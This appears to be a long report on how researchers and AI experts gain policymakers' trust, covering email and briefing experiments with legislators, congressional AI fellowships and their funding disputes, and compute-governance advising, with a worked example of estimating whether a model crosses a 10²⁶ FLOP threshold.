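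*Increasing the reach of science using tailored and targeted messages* (Scott and Pugel, 2022) describes four email trials, on Covid-19, violence, exploitation and policing. In three of the four, recipients engaged more often when the subject line contained the legislator's name or district.

Scott and Pugel also found that legislators engaged more with emails on subjects their committees handled. Penn State's *Advancing the relevance of research to policymakers during times of crisis* (2022) lists both findings as tactics that most often improved engagement, but the team randomised only the subject lines. A member of a judiciary committee probably opens an email on policing because policing is already part of her work. An expert with a limited number of emails to send should still start with her. Surprisingly, how common a problem was in a legislator's state barely predicted whether she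 would open an email on it.

Purtle and colleagues tested what the email should contain. They randomly assigned whole states to one of three versions so that legislators in the same state would not compare different emails.

| Content of the email and brief | First emails opened |
|---|---|
| State figures on harmful childhood experiences and their cost to public services | 22.8% |
| State figures without costs | 14.8% |
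| National figures without costs | 18.5% |

The version with costs did best, but the version with local figures alone unexpectedly did worse than the one with national figures. The results are less certain than the sample of 6,500 recipients suggests, because legislators in the same state tend to behave alike and Purtle and colleagues had only 50 states to assign. Once their analysis accounted for this, the differences were no longer statistically significant. The content did not affect how many recipients clicked through to the brief.

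The trial is a useful check on officials' stated preferences. In an earlier survey, state legislators, especially Republicans, called local data and economic evidence extremely important. But in the experiment, the version with costs raised the opening rate among Democrats and not among Republicans. Opening an email is a crude measure of interest, but the result suggests that experts should be careful about designing their approach around what legislators say they want.

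### Briefings in person

The political scientist Adam Zelizer talked to legislators himself rather than relying on email. *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information* (Zelizer 2018) reports his first experiment, and he explains how he did it in a Niskanen Center podcast interview, *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022).

As a doctoral student, he wanted to start a caucus in a southern state legislature to study how such groups influence policy. Someone he knew got him a meeting with the Speaker's chief of staff. An existing veterans' caucus took him on as an unpaid intern. In 2015 he met about 75 legislators. He had prepared briefings on 16 bills and picked four at random for each legislator. He gave each legislator a one-page report and about 15 minutes of discussion.

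For every 20 legislators Zelizer briefed, about one more publicly supported a bill by cosponsoring it. He calls this effect modest, but cosponsoring a bill is a much more serious commitment than a click.

The design also separates the effect of the information from the effect of the person who brings it. Every legislator in the experiment met Zelizer and heard about some of the 16 bills but not others. Any liking for him, or trust in him because he worked for the caucus, therefore applied equally to all the bills, so the extra cosponsors came from what he told legislators about particular bills. Nobody knows how many he would have won over as a stranger or a famous professor.

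He repeated the experiment in the same legislature in 2016, this time looking for effects on colleagues. Pairs of legislators shared an office suite, where their assistants sat together and talked all day. Pooling both years, he estimated that briefing one legislator affected her office mate about 60 per cent as much as it affected her. An expert's information can therefore reach people she has never met. This fits what the legislative director told Kirshenbaum about his office relying on friends of friends.

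Christian Fong, another political scientist, found a similar pattern in Congress without an experiment. He studied members who joined a committee in the middle of a term, usually because somebody had died, resigned or moved. Colleagues who had often cosponsored a new committee member's bills then voted with that member about four more times over the session. They already agreed on 73 per cent of votes, so the increase could come only from the remaining 27 per cent. This suggests that if one well-placed legislator listens to an outside expert, several others may follow.

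Both results may be weaker on AI. Zelizer's bills were mostly popular and obscure. One would have stopped student officers from losing part of a scholarship when military training required extra classes. He expects less influence on contested subjects, where legislators already have plenty of information. A technical clause in an AI bill might resemble the scholarship bill, but a vote on whether to regulate AI companies at all probably would not.

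### From a first contact to a trusted adviser

The cosponsors in Zelizer's experiment came closest to taking an adviser's word, since they put their names to a bill after a short conversation. Some of these teams also recorded requests for help, which are the best evidence on whether policymakers come back to an expert.

Every email from Purtle and colleagues ended by inviting the legislator to consult the lead researcher. About 20 recipients of the first email (roughly 0.3 per cent) did so, and the type of evidence in the email made no difference. In the pandemic trial, each mailing led on average to two meaningful contacts, such as a meeting, a question or an invitation to testify. At that rate, the 75 mailings would have produced about 150 contacts. That is a useful number for a few researchers who want to meet legislators, even though nearly all recipients ignored any given email. Scott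 and Pugel call such emails a "foot in the door" and say that relationships matter more.

The matching programme has produced more requests per office. *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact* (Scott, Crowley and colleagues, 2024) reports that ten congressional offices made 79 requests in an early pilot, and that about 30 researchers spent roughly 288 hours answering them. The article also cites an ethnography by an outside researcher, which found that offices in the later trial valued working directly with researchers and planned to continue.

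But the programme's staff arranged these exchanges and found someone to answer each request. An office that makes another request may trust the programme and hardly remember the researcher, much as Californian legislators trusted their research bureau without knowing who worked there. That may work well for the legislature, but it does little for a researcher who hopes to become the person an aide phones.

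Crowley and colleagues say their ultimate aim is for offices to keep bringing new questions to researchers after the first request. Testing this would require following the offices for several years after the staff stopped arranging meetings, and counting how often each office called the same researcher on its own initiative. Such a study would be expensive, and many of the aides would change jobs before it ended. The 2024 article presents a newer trial, but it is about how to engage researchers through a virtual platform and better emails.

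Trials with civil servants have had a different aim. Williamson's *Supporting Policy In Health with Research* describes a trial of a programme meant to make whole organisations better at finding and judging evidence. Six health agencies in Sydney all received the programme, but they started at different times, in random order, so that the agencies still waiting could serve as controls. Early findings were that the agencies valued research and took an active part. If the programme worked, their staff would have less need to take any one expert's word.

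The researchers may also have had too little contact with aides to build much trust. A typical researcher in the congressional pilot spent about six hours on it. A full-time fellow sees the same aides every day and has many more chances to gain or lose their trust. But fellowships can take only a handful of people a year, which is partly why Crowley and Scott developed the programme.

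## Fellowships, secondments and staff posts: career records and funding disputes

In 2018 a technologist on a congressional fellowship told an interviewer that at first he had probably made more work for his office than he saved, because colleagues had to fix what he did. Nobody set out to teach him. His colleagues were very busy, so he kept taking on small tasks for them until he became, in his words, "a guy they can trust".

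A fellow has months to get past the awkward beginning with an office, unlike a researcher who briefs it twice. Secondments are similar, except that the employer who lends the expert expects her back. In a staff post, the office itself hires and pays the expert.

### Getting a placement

Three American programmes place AI experts in Congress. TechCongress, founded in 2015 by former congressional aide Travis Moore, sends technologists there for a year. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which started in 2022, covers AI, biotechnology and other new technologies. It also places people in federal agencies and think tanks. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run science fellowships for half a century and added a small AI group in 2023.

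Horizon's process takes about a year from application to first day. Its call for 2027 fellows, which Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* reprints, sets out the steps:

1. Applicants answer written questions, attend interviews, supply references and do a short paid work test. The deadline was 30 August 2026, and Horizon planned to make most offers by the end of November.
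2. From January to March, the new fellows learn part time and online how the federal government works and how to write a policy memo. They then spend a weekend in Washington meeting people in the field.
3. In April and May they choose which hosts to approach. Horizon introduces them, comments on their applications and helps them prepare for interviews. It says that most fellows get several offers and that nearly all find a place.
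4. The fellow usually starts in the summer. The host directs her work and Horizon pays her.

Horizon does not require policy experience. It pays junior fellows $78,000 a year, ordinary fellows $130,000 and senior fellows at least $190,000, plus stipends. In 2023, when ordinary fellows earned $105,000, Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that paying too much would attract people who would later refuse a government salary. Horizon may worry less about this now, since it has raised the ordinary salary and added the senior grade.

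TechCongress asks applicants for a policy memo and personal essays, then interviews them over several rounds. In its early years it looked for people with science or engineering backgrounds, but according to Khan, in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections*, it has since taken journalists, geneticists and economists. Moore considers it a "red flag" when an applicant wants to work only on AI.

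Fellows may work on AI anyway, because that is what offices want. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists 15 fellows placed for 2026, nine of whom have AI in their portfolios. Ten of the 15 work in a legislator's personal office, where they often cover many other subjects. One fellow's portfolio includes space, cybersecurity, financial services and education. An AI specialist in such a post will probably spend part of the year on work outside AI.

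An expert may also not get the office she wanted. Victoria Houed applied in 2019 hoping to work on consumer protection, and ended up in the office of the Speaker of the House. She told Roll Call (*Trading startups for statutes*, 2026) that she had not realised how much seniority and committee seats mattered compared with good ideas. She later worked on AI policy at the Commerce Department.

### What fellows do all day

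The best description of the work comes from *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology* (Shorr, 2018), an evaluation that TechCongress arranged in its third year. The evaluator interviewed ten current and former fellows and seven of the senior aides (four Democrats and three Republicans) who had supervised them. He usually spoke to the fellow first so that he could ask the supervisor about the same events. He waited until the current fellows' third month to interview them so that they had some experience to describe.

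He asked each fellow which congressional tools they had used. Seven said letters from legislators to agencies or companies, six said hearings, and five said meetings in the office. Only two had worked on bills and one on amendments. Fellows can learn to write letters quickly, and a letter can get a company to act, whereas a bill takes longer than most fellows stay. Someone who takes a fellowship to write AI law will probably spend more time on letters than on bills.

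Fellows and supervisors said that fellows were especially useful when lobbyists and other visitors came in. Someone who has built software can tell when a company's claim about its own product makes no sense. In the economists' models, a listener who can inspect the evidence has much less to fear from a biased speaker, and a technical fellow gives an office some of that ability. The office therefore has less need to take outside experts at their word, including honest ones.

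Several fellows took on serious work within two months. One noticed in the first month that an agency had not made legally required updates to privacy protections. Another filled in for a departed colleague until the office found a replacement. Supervisors advised newcomers to study how the office worked before proposing anything ambitious. One supervisor wanted fellows to ask whether a policy was an improvement, but also whether it would get any attention and whether people back home would understand it.

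The fellows disagreed about how much their expertise had helped. One with a policy background credited his success more to being an activist than to being a technologist, and thought engineers know far more than an office can use. His account suggests that political skill matters more than the niche expertise that the anonymous policy worker recommended in 2023. But another fellow had become wary of advising outside his own field after he clashed with two other fellows over an issue he knew well. His caution suggests that an office will sometimes get bad advice if it treats any technologist as an expert on all technology.

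Shorr says he did not set out to find weaknesses. He treats the programme's success as evident from its placements and satisfied offices, and he put possible corrections in a separate, confidential report. The published evaluation is therefore good evidence of what fellows do but poor evidence of how well the programme works. His last question for supervisors was whether the fellow had changed whom they looked to as a trusted source on technology. This question matters most here, but the published findings do not include their answers.

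One supervisor preferred TechCongress fellows to some health policy fellows, who tended to watch. Another thought AAAS fellows had trouble leaving their research specialism behind. Each view is one person's opinion, and AAAS fellows are a varied group. AAAS placed more than 270 scientists and engineers across Congress and federal agencies in 2023, many times the size of a TechCongress class. Some come through professional bodies such as the American Chemical Society, which choose and pay their own fellows while AAAS helps place them in an office.

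### Serving staff, scientists on visits and British posts

The Foundation for American Innovation, where Hammond works, teaches people who already have policy jobs about AI. An aide who has worked in an office for five years already has her colleagues' confidence, which a fellow arriving with knowledge of AI still has to win. The aide may need to learn only enough to tell which outside expert is worth calling. A course cannot make her an engineer, but the office can use what she learns for as long as she works there.

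The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, runs a much shorter pairing scheme, which began in 2001. Research scientists spend a few days in Westminster with a member of parliament or a civil servant, who then visits the scientist at work. That is too short for anyone to become a trusted colleague, so the scheme is more like the first meetings in the Research-to-Policy Collaboration than a fellowship. But a scientist who gets on with her partner has somebody to call afterwards.

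For longer service, an AI expert in Britain can take a staff post at the AI Security Institute or a year's secondment to the technology department. An institute employee is publicly paid and has no outside sponsor to satisfy, but she may still have friends, habits of thought or financial interests from a previous job at an AI company.

Jade Leung's career followed this route. She studied AI governance at Oxford, worked on it at OpenAI, and then joined the institute, where she became chief technology officer. In 2025 she also became the prime minister's adviser on AI. Her career fits the policy worker's claim that advisers hold a relevant job first, though her field was new and few people had much experience in it. But she, like CSET, comes to mind because she succeeded.

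### A House post devoted to AI

Until late 2026, apparently no member of the House of Representatives had hired anyone onto their personal staff to work only on AI. Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign Congress is...*, reported in October that Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was recruiting a fellow to do this. The fellow will serve in the Congress that begins in January 2027, alongside the aide who already handles AI among other subjects.

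Moran introduced a bill in June 2026 that would require developers of the most advanced AI to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches. He sits on the tax and ethics committees and on a select committee on China. The China committee has technology staff but cannot send a bill to the House floor. Moran does not get the specialist staff briefings that members of the committees that write AI law get, so he has more reason than most to hire his own specialist.

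Fellows from TechCongress and Horizon already spent much of their time on AI in other offices. Moran's post differs because his office is recruiting the fellow itself, so it can set its own criteria. He is open to people with a background in AI, policy research or national security, so the fellow may not be a technologist. The post also depends only on Moran, so it should survive the change of majority. Irwin writes that other members may follow Moran's example.

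### What the career figures show

Both large AI fellowship programmes publish figures on what their alumni do next. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* reports that the programme had placed 130 fellows by December 2025, 35 of whom had gone on to full-time congressional jobs. Five of the 35 had just been hired, three by legislators' offices and two by committees. The Horizon Institute for Public Service's figures come mostly from its recruitment notices, such as *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*, a job advertisement from early 2026.

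| Programme | When reported | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechCongress | December 2023 | Two thirds of fellows want to stay in Congress, and just under a third can | Moore, its founder |
| TechCongress | December 2025 | 130 fellows placed, 35 of whom became congressional staff | TechCongress |
| TechCongress | February 2026 | Two thirds of alumni move into public service or nonprofits | Moore, in Roll Call |
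| Horizon | 2025 | All alumni went into policy, public service or graduate programmes | Horizon Institute for Public Service |
| Horizon | Early 2026 | More than 80 fellows placed since 2022 | Horizon Institute for Public Service |
| Horizon | Summer 2026 | Over 90 per cent of alumni moved into full-time policy or government jobs | Horizon's call, via Binghamton University |

The programmes measure different things. TechCongress's figure of 35 out of 130, or 27 per cent, counts only jobs in Congress. Horizon's 90 per cent includes jobs at think tanks, where many of its fellows worked in the first place. Horizon's drop from 100 per cent to "over 90" may come from a change of definition, since the earlier figure included graduate students. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, in which the charity evaluator Founders Pledge argues for giving Horizon more money, reports that all the alumni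 stayed in policy and public service and does not mention graduate school.

Roll Call reported that TechCongress had made 140 placements and had a 2026 class of 16. The programme lists 15 people in that class, but the difference is too small to matter.

None of these figures shows that a fellowship creates trust, because the programmes choose people who already want to work in policy and seem likely to be good at it. Zwetsloot said in 2023 that Horizon has to select people who are willing to work for public-sector pay in the long run. If it selects well, most fellows will stay in policy whether or not the fellowship teaches them anything.

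Measuring the fellowship's own effect would require tracking similar people who did not receive one, such as the candidates whom Horizon interviewed and narrowly rejected. If 70 per cent of them found policy jobs anyway, the fellowship could account for roughly 20 of Horizon's 90 percentage points, and if 90 per cent did, it could account for none. Neither programme reports such a comparison. Even if one did, a policy job would not show that anyone acts on a former fellow's advice.

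The 35 congressional hires are the most informative figure. Each employer had the chance to watch a fellow at work, usually for a year, before spending scarce salary money on her. The hires probably reflect real confidence, at least in the fellows' usefulness. But the share who stay also depends on budgets. By Moore's figures, at least half of the fellows who wanted to remain could not, and their offices may have trusted them just as much.

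Elections also affect whether fellows find staff jobs. Among the 2026 TechCongress fellows, two worked for Republican majority staff on House committees and two for the Democratic minority. Their year ends as the House changes hands, so they will be looking for work just as the Democrats gain committee posts to fill and the Republicans lose them. If the two who worked for Democrats get jobs and the other two do not, that will be little evidence of who gave better advice.

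### The dispute over Horizon

The best-known criticism of AI fellowships came in October 2023, when Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2022 it set aside nearly $3m for what became Horizon's first class.

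Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was relying on three senators to lead on AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. A fourth senator, Richard Blumenthal, was proposing licences for advanced AI and had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

The critics Politico cited worried about the funders' financial interests and their views on AI policy. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30m in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. A licensing law might protect both companies from smaller rivals. Open Philanthropy had long wanted Washington to guard against catastrophes from future AI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that legislators would neglect the harm that existing systems do through bias, misinformation and loss of privacy.

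The worry about profit looks weaker than the worry about ideas. Open Philanthropy replied that its money for OpenAI was a grant that bought no shares, and Moskovitz promised to give any return on his Anthropic investment to philanthropic work. But even if nobody gets richer, a funder that sincerely believes in one set of dangers has good reason to pay people who share that belief. In Crawford and Sobel's model, an expert's bias has the same effect whether it comes from money or conviction.

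Zwetsloot told Politico that Horizon's programme pursued no particular policy goals, did not screen applicants for their views on long-term risk and did not direct fellows to particular offices. But in an August 2022 document found by Politico, Open Philanthropy said that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said that it valued "ideological diversity" and expected no particular worldview. The wording no longer appeared on Horizon's website in 2023. It suggests that the funder's interests played some part in recruitment at the start, but not that they continued to do so.

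Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy the following month that Horizon refuses money from donors who seem to want specific policy outcomes. This rules out an explicit exchange of money for a particular policy, but it would not exclude a donor who funds fellowships because she expects that people who know a lot about AI will tend to share her concerns.

The offices replied that fellows worked under supervision and that legislators made the decisions. An aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said that its AI fellow had worked mostly on the CHIPS and Science Act, which was already law, and had since joined the committee's permanent staff. Politico showed that fellows had access to the drafting of AI law, but it did not identify any clause that a fellow had put into a bill or any decision that a fellow had changed.

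Politico found several of the placements on Horizon's own website, so Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, overstates the case by calling the influence covert. Still, a legislator who met one of the fellows might not have known who funded the fellowship. David Skaggs, a former chair of the board of the House's independent ethics office, called for full disclosure.

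### Company money and the AAAS fellows

Two months later, the same newspaper reported on more direct funding from AI companies. *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that AAAS had placed six AI fellows in Senate offices with money from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. The companies supplied about 35 per cent of the funding, and Horizon gave $150,000.

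The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI. At a dinner in July 2023, he told the head of AAAS that Congress would write AI rules before the next regular class of fellows arrived. He then asked friends, many of whom ran technology companies, for money. The fellows started in October.

AAAS said that the companies had no say in who became a fellow or where the fellow worked. None of the five companies funded AAAS's much larger general programme that year. But a company can benefit without choosing the fellows, because if most people with recent experience of advanced AI have worked in the industry, a programme that recruits AI experts quickly will draw on people the industry trained. Two of the six fellows had worked at large technology companies.

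Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, objected to both programmes. He argued that fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have a policy interest, or help write laws that could benefit those funders. He said most people would be concerned if large banks paid the staff of the banking committee.

Moore had founded TechCongress after a similar discomfort. As an aide a decade earlier, he could find nobody in Congress to explain a cybersecurity bill, so he asked a large technology company. TechCongress began with money from LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, but by 2023 it was refusing corporate donations and relying on foundations such as Knight and Ford. Foundations also have opinions, but these are less likely to concern a single clause of an AI bill.

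Some critics would keep the fellowships. Zach Graves, whose foundation has argued for rebuilding Congress's own expertise, thought company sponsorship of fellows "suboptimal" but saw the programmes as a valuable stopgap. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, whose office has hosted many fellows, said that better budgets would reduce the need for them. Kevin Kosar doubted that fellowships fix the shortage of expertise at all, because most fellows leave within a year or two and take their experience with them.

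### The rules on outside pay

The Senate allows outside bodies to pay fellows under certain conditions. According to the Senate Ethics Committee's *Prohibition of Unofficial Office Accounts*, the programme must exist mainly for the fellow's education, and the supervising senator decides whether it does. The committee's *Guide for Administrators* (2021) counts private-sector employees on loan as fellows, so the same conditions apply to secondments from companies.

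The educational test fits these programmes awkwardly. Fellows learn a lot, and Khan calls a TechCongress fellowship "essentially, a master's in Congress", but offices want fellows because they don't have enough staff. The fellow who stood in for a departed colleague was doing an ordinary aide's job, which the Senate's test is supposed to prevent. Shorr does not say, however, whether that fellow worked in the Senate or the House.

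The committee's guidance contains two versions of its conflict-of-interest rule. In the main text, a fellow whose pay comes primarily from a single company, individual or industry may not work on issues related to that funder's interests. The committee's answers to common questions apply the same restriction to a fellow whose programme has any outside funder.

Both of the 2023 disputes depend on this difference. AI companies provided 35 per cent of the money for the AAAS fellows, so those fellows could probably work on AI under the main text, but it is hard to see how they could under the broader version. Horizon's first class depended mainly on Open Philanthropy, and it is arguable whether a foundation with two main donors counts as a "single individual". The broader version would also cause problems for programmes that nobody objects to, since a scientific society has an interest in most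 science policy. The committee says that its rules depend on the facts of each case, so neither version is enough to show that any office broke them.

The Senate also requires disclosure. Under Rule 41, in the *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*, anyone who works there full time for more than 90 days must agree to follow the Senate's code of conduct. If a private body pays someone who stays longer than four weeks, her supervisor must report the payer and the amount when she arrives, every quarter and when she leaves. Highly paid fellows must also file a report on their own finances. The threshold was $150,160 in 2025, so Horizon's new senior fellows would normally have to file one if they went to the Senate.

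Offices have not always followed these rules. POGO's *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress* reviewed all 2,014 forms on public file in April 2016. About 27 per cent left out who paid the fellow, and 24 per cent left out how much. Among the Senate fellows whom one engineering society listed on its website, 76 per cent had no forms. Some fellows sponsored by other bodies had written only "AAAS". Even perfect compliance would fall short of what Skaggs wanted, because a form that names only the programme would not show which company or donor funded it.

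POGO also found fellows whose employers had a direct stake in their work. Sandia National Laboratories, which develops nuclear weapons, paid a fellow $124,000 while she worked for the Senate committee that oversees such laboratories. POGO conceded that she might have avoided anything to do with Sandia, and a laboratory spokesman said that its fellows never work on issues affecting the laboratories. But an earlier Sandia fellow had written that the laboratory gains an employee who can turn politics "into opportunities for the lab". Secondments are riskier than fellowships in this respect, because the expert soon returns to the organisation that sent her.

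The House's ethics manual forbids giving fellows duties that would benefit their sponsors, directly or indirectly, beyond what the fellows learn. But when POGO investigated, the House did not require anyone to report who was paying, so outsiders could not check whether the rule was being followed. POGO wanted the House to require disclosure and both chambers to publish their disclosure forms online, but it did not want to abolish fellowships.

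### Funding and criticism since 2023

Horizon has found more donors. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* collects tax filings that show $30.1m from 11 grantmakers between 2022 and 2024. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, gave $11.8m of it, or 39 per cent. Another 46 per cent came from the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which pass on money for donors whom the filings need not name, so the couple's true share could be well above 39 per cent. The smaller supporters hardly affect the couple's share. The Maurice Amado Foundation, which Horizon had mentioned in 2023, gave $10,000 that year, according to Granted AI.

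In 2026 attention moved to trips for permanent staff. In March, Sludge's *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (2026) reported that a nonprofit whose members include lobbyists for OpenAI and other companies had taken senior aides to San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York and London. In June, Shaw's *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (2026) described a visit to Austin, where a dozen aides met executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell and Samsung while the industry was pressing Congress to override state AI laws. The aides included staff for the co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force.

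## Compute governance: how a narrow specialism led to advisory work

The anonymous policy worker gave compute governance as one example of a young field that a newcomer could lead within a few years. Lennart Heim is probably its best-known newcomer. He trained as a computer engineer and was publishing on the computing power behind AI by 2022. When the US government issued a major rule on chip exports in January 2025, he was one of four experts brought in to explain it by ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology. Governments have since reversed several of the policies he works on, so his career also gives some idea of what happens to a specialist when policy changes.

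### Why computing power became a policy question

Developers need three main things to train an AI model: data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Heim made the case for regulating compute in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2023), *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Anyone can copy data and algorithms, but advanced chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make, and two groups can't use a chip's full capacity at once.

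Heim estimated that fewer than 100 organisations in the world, and probably fewer than 30, were ordering more than 1,000 chips for a couple of months at a time. A regulator could keep track of 30 organisations, but not of everyone who had downloaded a dataset.

Most leading AI developers also rent their chips from a cloud company or own a cloud business themselves. Cloud companies promise not to look at what their customers run, which is why Netflix is willing to rent servers from Amazon, a direct competitor. But they know how many chips each customer uses and for how long. A regulator could use this to estimate the size of a training run without reading anyone's data. A cloud company can also cut off a customer who does something dangerous, whereas a manufacturer can do little about a chip it has already shipped abroad.

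Wiblin doubted that this would work for long. Algorithms keep getting more efficient, so a model that needs a supercomputer today might eventually need only a home computer, and no government could monitor every home computer without intolerable intrusion. In their summary, the interviewers give compute governance a decade or two before that happens. Heim accepted that compute governance is mainly a way to gain time.

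### What the work requires

Few people could have spent decades on these questions, because until the 2010s training an AI model rarely took enough computing power to interest a government. Some engineers had spent their careers on chips, and some lawyers on export licences. Officials now needed people who understood some of both and knew how companies train models.

Much of the work is converting between units. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to certain foreign data centres. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule applies if a data centre provides companies from China and certain other countries with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Few legislators could say whether that is a lot, so an adviser has to convert it into units they know.

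The unit multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800, and 12 million units is about 760 H100s. In ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*, Chris McGuire, who worked on technology at the National Security Council under President Biden, similarly put the limit at about 800 H100s, or 200 of Nvidia's most advanced newer chips. An aide who doesn't understand the unit can still compare that limit with the thousands of chips, and sometimes perhaps hundreds of thousands, that McGuire said developers use to train or run the most capable models.

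Forecasting is another part of the job. Heim told RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro* that he had practised on CSET-Foretell, a public forecasting site, where he and a group met every two weeks to work on predictions. He said an exponential trend is the sign that "it's time to alert policymakers". He and his colleagues had found such a trend in the compute used for AI, which he told Wiblin was doubling every six months. At that rate, compute grows sixteenfold in two years, so a rule that takes two years to write may end up covering very different models from the ones officials had in mind.

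He also named two assumptions on which export controls depend: that AI systems will continue to need a lot of compute, and that chips will continue to improve. If chips stopped improving, a country cut off from the newest ones would not fall further behind. An adviser who states such assumptions tells officials what to monitor after the rule is in force.

Heim said that policymakers "just always love hardware" and assume that safeguards built into chips will work. He would reply that hardware is not secure, and that even an iPhone had taken years of work to become as secure as it is. Officials had more reason to believe this warning than his arguments for compute governance, because it was inconvenient for a specialist in controlling hardware.

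### From engineering to advising

Heim studied at RWTH Aachen and ETH Zürich and researched wireless systems and embedded systems, the small computers inside other devices. He then co-founded Epoch, which measures trends in AI, and joined the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation founded in Oxford. He led its work on compute governance, according to Lawfare's *Lennart Heim*.

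From January 2024 to December 2025 Heim worked at RAND, a large American research organisation that has advised the government since the 1940s. Just Security's *Lennart Heim* records that he led compute research in its technology and security centre and taught at its graduate school. He is now an independent researcher in Washington and says that he still regularly advises both governments and AI companies. An official seeking his advice would want to know about his work for AI companies, which he discloses on his website.

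Part of Heim's route to officials is public. GovAI's *Lennart Heim*, a list of his publications, includes replies to several official requests for evidence. The British government asked about the country's future computing needs, and three American bodies asked about national AI priorities, accountability, and a shared computing resource for researchers. Anyone can answer such a request, so a reply is not evidence of trust, but it reaches officials who already have a question, unlike most unsolicited papers. After the British review appeared, the GovAI team responded again, objecting that the review had not addressed how to make sure people used the new computing power responsibly.

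ChinaTalk invited Heim back in 2025 for its *EMERGENCY POD*, after the US government banned sales to China of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, and then allowed them for a 15 per cent fee. But these repeat invitations came from a journalist. Heim's account of advising governments fits the first half of the definition of a trusted adviser, but the public record does not show which officials called him or whether any acted on his advice without checking it.

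Ben Buchanan's influence is easier to document because he went into government. He directed a project on AI and cybersecurity at CSET, a Georgetown think tank, until CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, brought him into the White House. Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets the government borrow experts from universities and other bodies. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed it each month. According to the Washington Examiner, the news site Semafor called him "one of the key architects" of the administration's effort to restrict chip exports.

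The possible conflict of interest described in the article concerns CSET's funding, which included $97m from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. Buchanan replied that he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He could put his knowledge directly into policy, whereas an outside expert like Heim depended on someone in a job like Buchanan's asking for advice.

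### Publications and policy dates

If specialists' papers had led directly to the policies, the papers should have come first. Only some of them did.

| Date | Policy | Heim's work at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China | In February, he and colleagues had published estimates of how fast training compute was growing |
| October 2023 | President Biden's executive order sets a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations | The same month, he co-wrote a proposal that cloud companies should identify their largest AI customers |
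| December 2023 | EU negotiators agree the AI Act, with a threshold of 10²⁵ | His co-written paper on compute thresholds followed in May 2024 |
| January 2025 | Biden's government issues the AI diffusion rule, and President Trump revokes the 2023 order | He explained the diffusion rule for RAND and ChinaTalk |
| September and December 2025 | California and New York enact laws that use 10²⁶ | He left RAND in December |
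| November 2026 | The US limits the computing power that foreign data centres can rent to Chinese companies | He was an independent researcher |

The thresholds are set in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Biden's order required developers to tell the government about models above 10²⁶ FLOP. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk", which gives its developer extra duties.

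American and European regulators were already using compute thresholds when Heim's paper on them was written, according to its abstract, so the paper can't have given regulators the idea. It explains what a threshold can do and argues that regulators should use it as a first filter to pick out models for closer study. Advisers probably do a lot of this kind of work, explaining the consequences of a number an official has already chosen.

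On his first day back in office, Trump revoked the order that introduced the 10²⁶ figure, but California used the same figure in a law passed eight months later, and New York followed. An expert who had learned the subject for one government could use the same knowledge to advise two others.

### Would a model fall under a 10²⁶ rule?

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from.) An aide asks a compute specialist whether a rule that applies above 10²⁶ FLOP would cover the model.

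Specialists often begin with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Processing a token takes two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. This model has 400 billion parameters and was trained on 40 trillion tokens, so the total is 6 × 400 billion × 40 trillion, or 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is 4 per cent below the threshold, so the rule seems not to apply.

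Yet the company may have rounded its figures or used a word differently from the specialist, and either could change the answer.

| What the company turns out to mean | Training compute | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly what it told the aide | 9.6 × 10²⁵ | No |
| 410 billion parameters and 41 trillion tokens, both rounded down | 1.01 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| The original figures, plus 5 per cent more compute for later fine-tuning | 1.01 × 10²⁶ | Yes, if fine-tuning counts |
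| 40 trillion tokens of text, which the model processes twice | 1.92 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
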